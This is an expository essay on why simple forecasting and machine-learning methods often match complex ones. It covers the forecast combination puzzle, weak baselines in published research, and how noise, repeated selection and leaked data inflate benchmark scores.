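Economists' forecasts tend to meet this condition. Elliott examined forecasts of American GDP from the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of 1,229 pairs of forecasters, only one had negatively correlated errors, and most had similar error variances. He also formed 9,015 groups of three forecasters and used the first two thirds of each group's record to estimate weights for combining their forecasts. The weighted forecasts necessarily beat the simple average on that part, but on the last third the simple average was more accurate in more than half of the groups. The groups overlap, so they amount to far fewer than 9,015 independent tests. Some groups also had as few as 15 forecasts in common, and having so few favours the simple average.

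The forecasters' error variances and covariances form a square table with one row per forecaster. Elliott also proved that equal weights are optimal if and only if every row of this table has the same sum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, call an equivalent condition the "Golden Criterion" and write that earlier work had missed it, but Elliott had proved it fifteen years before.

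Their application to American shares is more useful. They used 13 economic and financial predictors to forecast how much the shares would earn above Treasury bills, and used past data to choose how far to move from estimated towards equal weights. For forecasts one month ahead, the weights chosen this way were almost equal. At 12 and 24 months, some versions of the estimated weights again predicted better than equal weights. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the predictors' signal, which is weak compared with the noise over a single month.

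Another explanation attributes much of the puzzle to the tests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that, in general settings, the usual tests of forecast accuracy can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones. Both combinations contain the same forecasts, and the variation in those forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights. A study that finds no significant advantage for estimated weights therefore doesn't show that they are useless. This explanation is compatible with the one based on estimation error. In the worked example, the largest possible gain is 1.1%, and a test would need a very long record to detect it.

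### Unit weights in psychology

Psychologists had met the same problem when predicting outcomes from several measurements. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a linear model proper if its weights are chosen to fit the data best, as in ordinary regression. An improper model gets its weights some other way. In the simplest version, the researcher puts the variables on a common scale and gives each a weight of one, or minus one if higher values predict a lower outcome.

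One of Dawes's examples predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. That figure doesn't show how many unhappy couples also did, though Harford adds that later small studies reached the same conclusion.

Dawes mainly compared equal-weight formulas with expert judgement and found the formulas better. Cook (2013), in *Robustness of equal weights*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman as saying that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as well as the regression that was optimal on the original sample. Equal weights are biased, because no two variables matter exactly equally, but they make up for it by having no variance from estimation.

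Equal-weight formulas still contain a good deal of knowledge. Someone has already decided that sex and arguments matter, that shoe size doesn't, and that arguments count against happiness. A researcher with 200 candidate variables and no idea which are relevant can't just add them up, and would have to fit a model.

### When the process changes

More data reduces estimation error, but only if the future resembles the past. In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) forecast economic growth with up to 73 predictors per country, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable over time and on average worse than a forecast from past growth alone, but combinations often did better. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, reacted least to how well each predictor had done recently.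 Stock and Watson found this difficult to explain with a theory in which the process generating the data stays the same.

The worked example shows how much a change in the forecasts' relative accuracy can hurt a fitted weight. Suppose the forecaster knows, without estimation error, that 0.59 is the best weight. Then the two forecasts swap places, so that the first has an error variance of 1.2 and the second has 1. The weight of 0.59 now gives a variance of 0.851, while equal weights still give 0.824. Compared with equal weights, the fitted weight raises the variance by 0.027 if the swap happens and lowers it by 0.009 if it does not. The forecaster would therefore have to be more than 75% sure that the old ranking will last to prefer the fitted weight.

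Real changes are rarely so neat, but theory supports the general point. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) credits David Hendry and Michael Clements with showing that methods that try to find the best weights may do worse than a plain average when every candidate model is somewhat wrong and the underlying variables shift abruptly.

The statistician David Hand argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, usually achieve most of the available accuracy, and that elaborate ones add small gains. Researchers measure these gains on test cases from the same population as the training data, but the population changes once the classifier is in use. For example, a bank trains its classifier on past borrowers and applies it to later applicants, who may face a different economy and different loans. Even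 a modest change can outweigh the gain from a more elaborate classifier, and so can errors in the labels or disagreement about which mistakes matter most.

Hand's argument implies that a complex classifier's small advantage on a held-out test from the same period as the training data is weak evidence of an advantage later. A large advantage is more likely to last. A simple classifier, such as a linear rule fitted to past borrowers, also goes out of date, and a bank can retrain either kind on recent data.

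Retraining on recent data alone increases variance because it leaves fewer observations. The winner of a 2018 contest to forecast grocery sales in Ecuador still fitted his models to no more than the last five of his 55 months of data, because this worked better on his validation data (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020, *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*).

### When fitting more pays

The same arithmetic shows how complex methods can predict better than simple ones. A forecaster can reduce variance by finding more data on the same quantity, or can add a part that removes a large bias.

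The 90 past errors in the example can come from several series. If ten related series share the same best weight, and their errors are independent of each other, nine errors from each are enough. If the best weights differ a little, the shared estimate is slightly wrong for every series, but this bias may add much less error than estimating ten separate weights would. Joint learning can therefore make one large model simpler than many small ones, in that it estimates fewer numbers from the same data. Fitting three smoothing constants to each of 100,000 series requires 300,000 estimates, and a single network for the whole collection may need fewer.

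A method can learn from many series jointly without using a neural network. In a 2014 contest to forecast Walmart's weekly sales by department, the winner extracted the seasonal and holiday patterns that stores shared and used them to remove noise from each store's series. He then applied ordinary forecasting methods to the cleaned series and averaged the results. Bojer and Meldgaard report that one exponential-smoothing model on the cleaned data would have won by itself. A much simpler entry was only 4% worse. It took a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted it for growth and warm days.

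Joint learning is a leading explanation for why machine learning succeeded in M4 and M5, but nobody has isolated its effect in the winning entries. Bojer (2022), in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods*, proposes ablations to find out which components mattered.

Outside variables help if they contain information that the history of the series does not. Otherwise, they add variance to the forecast without reducing its bias. In a 2015 contest for the Rossmann chain of shops, contestants needed data on promotions and holidays to do well. The winner's error was 74% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. A plain median for each combination of shop, weekday, year and promotion status captured part of this gain, and the winner beat that median by 31%. The Walmart contestants had temperatures, fuel prices, consumer prices and unemployment figures, but the two best entries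 used none of them. In another Walmart contest, on sales around storms, the winner had records of the actual weather but said they helped only slightly.

A long history reduces variance if the process is stable. It also lets a method estimate patterns that a short history can't show, such as a yearly cycle. The grocery winner used five months of data, which is too short to estimate a yearly cycle, so its approach depended on having to forecast only 16 days ahead.

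### Pretrained forecasters

The developer fits a pretrained network such as TimesFM-3 on a collection of other series before a user applies it to a new one. If the user does no further fitting, which is called zero-shot use, the avoidable error is mostly bias from differences between the new series and that collection.

In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, Tan Jerome and Simon (2026) measured how much data a classical forecasting method needs to match a pretrained network. They compared six pretrained networks from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families with four classical methods on 30 public datasets. The classical methods were a seasonal naive forecast, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. They learned from the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the training data. The break-even point is the smallest share of the training data at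 which the best classical method matches the best zero-shot network.

On 16 datasets, the classical methods never caught up with the networks. On six others they caught up using at most 5% of the data, and on the remaining eight they needed at least 20%. On two of those eight, the networks were ahead again once all the data was available. The break-even points ranged from 21 to 22,177 observations.

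Seven of the eight late cases were short series, as one would expect if variance was limiting the accuracy of the classical methods. On monthly data from the M3 competition, ARIMA with the full history had a scaled error of 0.60 and the best network had 2.06. The six early cases were mostly smooth series in which each value is close to the one before. Repeating the last value or lightly smoothing the data has little bias on such series, so pretraining adds little. Tan Jerome and Simon had expected noisy series to break even early and found the opposite.

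The researchers suggest starting with a zero-shot network, without a trial, when a dataset has fewer than 700 training observations and some seasonality. Ten datasets met these conditions, and no classical method won on any of them with less than a fifth of the history. But on six of the ten, that was too little data to fit a classical method under the study's rules, and classical methods caught up on five as the history grew. For other datasets, the researchers tried to predict the break-even category from features such as length and seasonality. Their predictor was right 40% of the time, while always guessing "the networks win" would have been right 53% of the time. They recommend a short trial on 5 to 10% of the data instead.

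The classical methods could have been stronger, since the researchers did not tune them and their versions of exponential smoothing and ARIMA could not represent a season longer than 24 steps. A day of data recorded every 15 minutes has 96 steps, so these two methods could not model the daily cycle directly. Both 15-minute datasets are among the 16 that the networks won. The networks may also have trained on some of the public datasets. The count of 16 therefore probably overstates the networks' advantage slightly, but on several datasets that advantage was far too large for tuning alone to explain easily. On hourly pedestrian counts, for example, the best network scored 0.38 and the best classical method 1.29.

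### Very large networks

Very large neural networks do not follow the U-shaped curve often drawn in textbooks, in which error on new data falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as variance grows. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a different pattern, which they called double descent. The error first falls, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, and then falls again as the model grows, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

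The usual explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the data, including the noise, and that fit may require large swings between the data points. A much larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and common training methods tend to find a smooth one. Its predictions change less from one training sample to another, so its variance is lower even though it has more parameters.

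Double descent refutes the idea that more parameters always mean more variance. Expected squared error still divides into noise, squared bias and variance, because that division is algebra and holds for a network of any size. Double descent also doesn't change the combination puzzle, since the forecaster there fits a single weight and never reaches the second descent. And a network can still predict worse when the process generating the data changes.

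How much a method's forecasts vary depends less on its number of parameters than on how much it has to learn from the data at hand and how strongly its design or earlier training limits what it can learn. Tan Jerome and Simon also fine-tuned their networks, which means training them further on the target series. They mainly used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones. With the full training data, the best fine-tuned network was more than 5% better than the best zero-shot network on three datasets and more than 5% worse on eleven. The worst losses, up to 52%, came on short series. Updating all the parameters could make the results even worse. On a short series of monthly hospital data, the largest Moirai network had 311 million parameters throughout, but its scaled error rose from 1.22 in zero-shot use to between 20 and 26 after full fine-tuning on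 the smallest samples.

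## How weak comparisons make new methods look better

Complex methods can lose to simple ones on new data because of estimation error. Yet most papers that introduce a complex method report that it beat the baseline, partly because the baseline was often weaker than it needed to be.

Researchers usually build a method around an idea, then try dozens of settings on validation data, fix bugs and keep whatever works. The baseline gets less attention. They may run it once with its default settings, or copy its score from an older paper where nobody had a reason to tune it either. They may give it less data, a shorter history or less computing time, and sometimes they leave out the strongest simple method. They then credit the whole difference in scores to their idea. This can happen without dishonesty, because people work harder on their own method and reviewers can't easily see how many settings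 they tried for each one.

Leaving aside differences in data and computing time,

reported gain = effect of the idea + gain from tuning the new method − gain from tuning the baseline

Suppose a standard method answers 60% of test questions correctly with its default settings and 64% after tuning. Ten research groups publish in turn, each adding an idea that has no effect. The first group tunes its own method but leaves the standard one at its defaults. Each later group tunes its own method and compares it with the previous group's method at default settings.

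| Paper | Baseline with default settings | New method after tuning | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% (standard method) | 64% | 4 points |
| 2 | 60% (method from paper 1) | 64% | 4 points |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 60% (method from paper 9) | 64% | 4 points |

The tenth method scores 64%, which the standard method could have reached with tuning before the first paper appeared, even though the reported gains added together would bring the score to 100%. Significance tests would not expose the problem, because the difference between a tuned and an untuned method is real. Even an idea that lowered the score by one point would look like a three-point gain. The second paper contains a clue, since it gives 60% for a method originally reported at 64%, but readers will miss it if every group uses its own version of the test data.

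### Search engines: ten years of gains that did not add up

Research on search engines had a similar problem. *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Timothy Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, 2009) collected the scores from 108 papers that two leading conferences published between 1998 and 2008. The papers tested how well a system ranks the documents in a fixed collection for a new query. Most claimed improvements, many of them statistically significant, but the scores showed no upward trend over the decade. On one collection from the late 1990s, Terrier, a free search program released in 2005, beat all but four of the results published after its release.

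The papers surveyed in *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) used 83 variants of 11 underlying collections, which made their results hard to compare. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues blame researchers' habit of reporting only their own experiments for letting a lack of overall progress go unnoticed.

Very few of the later papers beat the best entry from the public evaluation that had introduced each collection. As Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, the best of many entries may owe its place partly to luck, but the later researchers had the benefit of hindsight, which the original teams lacked. The stagnation was not universal, since scores kept rising on one web-search task from 2003.

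The audit prompted workshops on reproducible research, but researchers kept comparing new methods with weak baselines. In 2018 the computer scientist Jimmy Lin complained of "neural hype", citing two recent papers whose neural networks did no better than a well-tuned method based on matching words. He took the complaint back a year later because BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, clearly beat well-tuned baselines at ranking documents.

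### Recommender systems: baselines nobody had tuned

*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural methods for recommending products or films. The team could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods often beat six of those. One of these simple methods, nearest neighbours, recommends what people with similar histories chose. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) extended the audit to 12 reproducible methods published between 2015 and 2018, and found that simple methods could beat 11 of them. The audits provide no direct evidence about the methods the team could not reproduce.

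In 2019, Steffen Rendle and colleagues carefully tuned matrix factorisation, a standard technique that describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers, on a public collection of film ratings. Papers had used the technique as a baseline on this dataset for five years. The tuned version beat the reported score of every newer method.

### Long-range forecasting: crediting the wrong part

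The Transformer is the network design behind today's language models. It learns how much each element of a sequence should draw on every other element. From 2019 to 2022, researchers adapted it to forecast hundreds of steps ahead and reported large gains over older methods.

*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the older methods in these comparisons forecast one step at a time and used each forecast as input for the next, so errors built up, while most of the Transformers predicted all the future values at once. To see how well this approach could do by itself, Zeng and colleagues built a baseline that also predicts everything at once but has a single linear layer, so each future value is a weighted sum of past values. They compared three versions of it with five Transformers on nine datasets. In most cases, the linear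 model's error was 20 to 50% lower than the best Transformer's. On daily exchange rates, even the naive forecast had a squared error 31 to 45% lower than the best Transformer's.

The most likely explanation is that earlier papers credited the Transformer with a gain that came from predicting all the values at once. Zeng and colleagues did not make the Transformers forecast step by step to prove this, but they showed that the rest of the Transformer was unnecessary for the gain.

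Researchers responded by changing both the baselines and the Transformers. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (2026) reports that almost all the lightweight models it surveys now predict the whole horizon at once. PatchTST, a 2023 Transformer that reads a series in short segments, beat the earlier Transformers and lost to the linear model only occasionally. Several more models followed, and most of their developers reported that their model won the large majority of comparisons.

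*There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these leading models, including DLinear, one of the linear versions from 2022. The team trained more than 3,500 networks on 14 datasets, tuned every model's settings, and ran each final version with three random seeds. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of about 3, and the average ranks for squared error ran from 2.93 to 3.21. DLinear came last, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

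Their check on tuning shows how earlier papers had produced clearer winners. On weather data, tuning cut DLinear's squared error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. Some earlier papers had given every model the same 96 time steps of history to be fair. But Zeng and colleagues had warned that the linear model does poorly with fewer than 336, so equal settings put it at a disadvantage. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (Abdelmalak, 2025) finds that most methods are still compared at 96 steps.

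*There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), an expanded version of the audit, covers eight models and about 5,000 networks and reaches the same conclusion. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) argue that better testing alone won't solve the problem, because researchers compare whole architectures and overlook basic design choices that could explain the results.

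Papers also still commonly copy baseline scores from earlier work. *Most-Recent Anchoring with Recurrent Ordering for Time Series Forecasting* (October 2026) takes its long-range baseline scores from an earlier paper. It also follows that paper's rule for choosing the history length, which makes the comparison fairer, but it relies entirely on other researchers' tuning of the baselines.

### Differential equations: faster than a needlessly slow solver

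Engineers simulate the flow of air or water by solving partial differential equations. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on the solver's output can produce an approximate answer much faster.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 82 papers that compared the speed of neural networks with that of standard solvers on fluid-related equations. Of these, 76 claimed that the network was faster, and 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline.

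They judged each comparison by two rules. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Suppose a solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and one second on a coarse grid. Someone who ignored the difference in accuracy could conclude that the solver is a hundred times faster than itself. The second rule is to compare against a solver that is efficient for the problem, which takes expertise that many machine-learning researchers lack.

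McGreivy and Hakim then redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard solver outperformed the network in seven, and the network kept a smaller advantage in the other three. The speed-up reported in the most cited paper fell from up to 1,000 times to 7. Another network, reported as 12 times faster than the standard solver, was 35 to 500 times slower in the new comparison. They mostly chose highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

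They also looked for comparisons that researchers had left out. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn from the equation itself, are known to be slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 papers on these networks, only 5 mentioned speed relative to standard solvers in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver. This contrast is somewhat unfair, because a paper had to compare speeds to be among the 76. But only 7 of the 60 gave the comparison anywhere, so readers of these papers would rarely learn that the method is slower.

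The review excluded weather forecasting, where neural networks have since passed a much harder test. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network operationally alongside its physics-based model. The neural network had already outperformed that model on many measures.

### Gene perturbation: a baseline that adds two numbers

Biologists switch genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of other genes changes. They can't try every combination, so several groups have trained large neural networks to predict the results. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them pretrained on large collections of single-cell data.

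In the first test, the models learned from experiments that activated 100 genes one at a time and from 62 experiments that activated two genes together. They then predicted the results for 62 other pairs. The baseline added the two genes' separately measured effects and used no data on pairs. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline. The second test used genes that the training experiments had not perturbed, and no deep model consistently beat a linear model or even the average of the training results.

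Earlier papers reported better results partly because their baselines were easy to beat. One baseline, a model called CPA, was not designed to predict the effects of new genes. The paper on scGPT, one of the pretrained networks, used a linear baseline that appears to have predicted no change for any gene it had not seen.

Pretraining did help in one form, when the data was closely related to the task. A simple linear model pretrained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line consistently did best.

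Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also beat the leading deep models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. But *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes the negative results largely to how researchers scored the predictions. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, from 2026, finds that simple baselines nearly solve about 40% of the cases it examines but miss a reproducible signal in others.

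### Baselines built automatically

Building a good baseline takes time and knowledge of the task, and reviewers rarely have the means to do it. The October 2026 study by Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could build one. Its 36 tasks came from open-access papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals, and ranged from predicting the solubility of chemicals to predicting finger movements from nerve signals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 had one chance to write and run a script, with 30 minutes to run on four processors. It had no web access, pretrained networks or test answers. The researchers repeated this five times per task and used the median score.

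The automatic baselines matched or beat the published deep-learning model on 12 of the 36 tasks. They recovered a median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7% of the gap between the null baseline and the published model. The mean is lower because they recovered less than half of the gap on six tasks. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, molecular structures or atomic coordinates instead of a table of features, though the baselines did well on some other tasks with such inputs.

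These figures leave out 23 of the 180 attempts, which produced no usable predictions, almost always because of an ordinary programming error. If each failure counts as zero, the mean falls to 79.6% and the median stays at 95.5%. Leaving the failures out is reasonable when judging how strong a quick baseline can be, because a researcher can rerun a script that crashes. The lower mean is a better estimate of what to expect from a single attempt.

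For at least 23 of the 36 tasks, the description also stated the published score the language model was supposed to match, and the model read the description in every attempt. This probably made little difference, since the score reveals no test answers and each attempt had only one run. An audit found no script in the main experiment that used the score.

A greater worry is that Claude may have seen the papers or data during training. A side experiment on nine tasks suggests memory was not the main reason it succeeded. The median share of the gap was 88% when Claude had the full paper and all the data, and 82% with the data alone. With the abstract but no training data, it fell to 17%.

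All 36 tasks came from studies with public data, and nobody knows whether papers that keep their data private have better or worse baselines. Finding a problem in a third of these tasks therefore doesn't show that a third of all deep-learning papers in science have it. However, the team chose the tasks without looking at any baseline results.

"Simple" is also a loose description of these baselines. The instructions asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and the limits on time and hardware were meant to keep it simple, but of the 157 successful scripts, 85 used boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for neural networks. Ellington and colleagues also copied the deep-learning scores from the papers, the same shortcut that weakened baselines in the earlier cases. It probably does less harm here, because those scores came from the inventors, who had good reason to tune their methods.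 But on 13 tasks, the team compared a result from one split of the data with a published figure for several splits, so a narrow win or loss on those tasks means little.

### Objections to the audits

Critics can skew comparisons too, because they choose which papers to test and may tune the simple method harder if they expect it to win. Zeng and colleagues calculated their reported margins by comparing the best of their three linear versions on each test with the best Transformer. For the longest exchange-rate forecasts, this gives a margin of 46%, compared with 19% for the simplest version. The choice does not change the overall result, because the simplest version also beat every Transformer on the electricity, traffic, exchange-rate and weather data.

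Brigato and colleagues built a hybrid of two earlier models and report that it beat one of the two on 11 of 14 datasets, with a p-value of 0.05. But they compared 15 pairs of models, and chance alone would produce about one result at that level.

A good check on a critic's copy of a complex method is whether it reaches the method's published score. On three commonly used datasets, Brigato and colleagues got results similar to or better than those in the original papers. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the deep models with default settings and limited further training to three days. This could have hurt the models' performance, so the team asked the models' inventors to review the code. CPA's inventors sent a correction, but it made the model worse, so the team kept the original version.

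Another objection is that a complex idea may win later even if its first versions lose. For example, neural networks did badly in the M3 forecasting competition but helped win M4, and pretrained language models succeeded at search where earlier networks had not. An audit tests particular programs at a particular time, so it can't show that an idea will never work. But the possibility of later success isn't evidence that the current version works. In gene perturbation, *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) again finds that a trivial linear baseline beats the deep models it tests on one widely used dataset.

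Accuracy is also only one aim. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) criticises the habit of judging long-range forecasters by small reductions in error. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline may offer less scientific insight than a more complex method with the same accuracy.

The additive gene baseline is an extreme case. Biologists often study pairs of genes to find interactions, in which the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. The additive model assumes there are no interactions, so it can't find any, however low its error, and a deep model with a larger error might still be more useful. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested this by checking which interactions each deep model predicted. None of them did better than a baseline that always predicts no change, which in effect flags an interaction wherever the two separate effects add up to something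 large.

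## How chance, repeated selection and leaked test data inflate scores

A new method can beat even a well-tuned baseline by luck. Every benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and another equally suitable set would produce slightly different scores. Luck inflates scores more when a developer tries many versions and reports only the best. A method can also score well because the answers were in its training data.

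### Noise in a single comparison

Suppose two coding agents attempt the same 500 tasks. Agent A alone solves 7% of them and agent B alone solves 5%, so A leads by 2 percentage points. Both agents succeed or both fail on the other 88%, which doesn't affect the lead.

Give each task a value of 1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are the two shares, the values average a − b and their squares average a + b, so their variance is a + b − (a − b)². Over n independent tasks,

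variance of the lead = (a + b − (a − b)²) ÷ n

The variance of the lead is (0.12 − 0.0004) ÷ 500, or about 0.00024. Its square root, the standard error, is about 1.5 points. A 95% confidence interval for the lead is roughly −1 to 5 points, so B could still be the better agent.

An 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point lead at the usual 5% significance level requires enough tasks to make that lead about 2.8 standard errors. That takes 2.8² × 0.1196 ÷ 0.02², or about 2,350 tasks.

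*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question in this way. If A solves 52% of the tasks and B solves 50%, using only these totals gives a standard error of 3.2 points, twice as large as the question-by-question comparison gives. That calculation ignores that mostly the same tasks are hard for both agents.

Agents that disagree on only 12% of tasks are unusually alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that, on most benchmarks, the per-task variance of the difference between two models' scores is about p(1 − p), where p is the share of tasks a model solves. At 50% this is 0.25, about twice the variance in the example. The standard error on 500 tasks is then 2.2 points, and detecting a 2-point lead takes about 4,900 tasks.

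### Repeated runs and related tasks

Two agents' results differ partly because each agent's own results vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds, ten times per setup, on SWE-bench Verified, where agents try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

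The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Tiny rounding differences in the computation still led to different words, usually within the first 1% of the text. In one case, a model's first 93 tokens were identical in two runs. It then wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and ended up with a faulty fix, while in the second it looked through a whole directory and solved the problem.

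The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, this implies that two runs of the same agent produce different outcomes on more than a fifth of the tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point gain reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

These numbers cover only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so more runs can't show whether a gain would carry over to other tasks. Wang separates the two sources of error and finds that in most paired comparisons the randomness of the answers contributes more error than the choice of questions, so repeated runs are often worthwhile. In one comparison of two models in training, averaging the results of five successive versions of each raised one model's lead from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

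But repeating each question helps only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference an evaluation can reliably detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Under the same assumptions, even unlimited answers would only reduce it to 6.6, and going lower would require more questions.

The formula for the standard error also assumes that the tasks are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will often miss several of its questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error tripled, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The standard error almost doubled for a mathematics test that repeats 250 problems in ten languages. Bug reports from the same software project may be related in the same way.

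Developers often ignore these complications. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Solomon Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

### Differences between computers

The memory and processors of the computer an agent works on can affect its score. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents complete tasks by typing commands. The company ran the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The agent scored 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, which stopped its environment as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

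Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely changed because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. With no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now succeed with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages.

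The limits can therefore favour one agent over another. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science tools and, under a strict limit, run out of memory before writing any code. Other models avoid the problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Repeating a test on the same machines can't remove this kind of error, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. This is a rule of thumb from one company that mostly tested its own models, but it is consistent with the statistical errors above.

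Benchmark maintainers have started to correct such problems. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes changes to 28 tasks in version 2.1. The largest gains came on tasks that agents had failed because of changed software, mismatched resources or wrong instructions. According to Marten in *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the researcher who wrote Anthropic's study devised the method for setting resource limits in a later version.

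Technical problems can determine which tasks count toward a score. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. An agent that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a developer builds twenty scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on 100 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.87 on average, so the best score will on average be about 1.87 × 5, or 9 points, too high. An automated search through scaffolds can inflate the best score in the same way, with far more candidates.

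If all twenty scaffolds attempt the same tasks, their errors are not independent. An easy set of tasks raises every score, and this shared luck doesn't help one scaffold beat the others. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the part that differs between scaffolds has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. The average bias shrinks by the same factor:

| Scaffolds tried | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
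|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points | 4.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |

Running a baseline on the same tasks cancels the luck it shares with the scaffolds, but not the bias from picking the highest-scoring scaffold. If the scores of any two systems, including the baseline, had a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of twenty equally good scaffolds would beat an equally good baseline by 6.6 points on average.

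The developer can remove the bias by retesting the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The developer can also use a stricter significance test. The simplest correction for twenty tries, the Bonferroni method, requires a lead of about 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0. It works however correlated the scaffolds' scores are, but when the scaffolds are very similar, it is stricter than necessary and can miss real gains.

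Selection is especially risky on small tests. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that developers often use to test reasoning models, has 30 problems a year. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so a developer who keeps the best of a few training runs can easily gain several points by luck. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) warns about such pitfalls.

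### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In the paper's simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

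Companies have good reasons to test several versions and release the best one, but the score used to choose it is too high. Counting only votes cast after the choice in the public score would remove this bias. Singh and colleagues instead propose publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time.

Private testing also gives companies more prompts and votes to train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows how much a model can gain by adapting to the Arena, but the experiment didn't measure how much any company has gained. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

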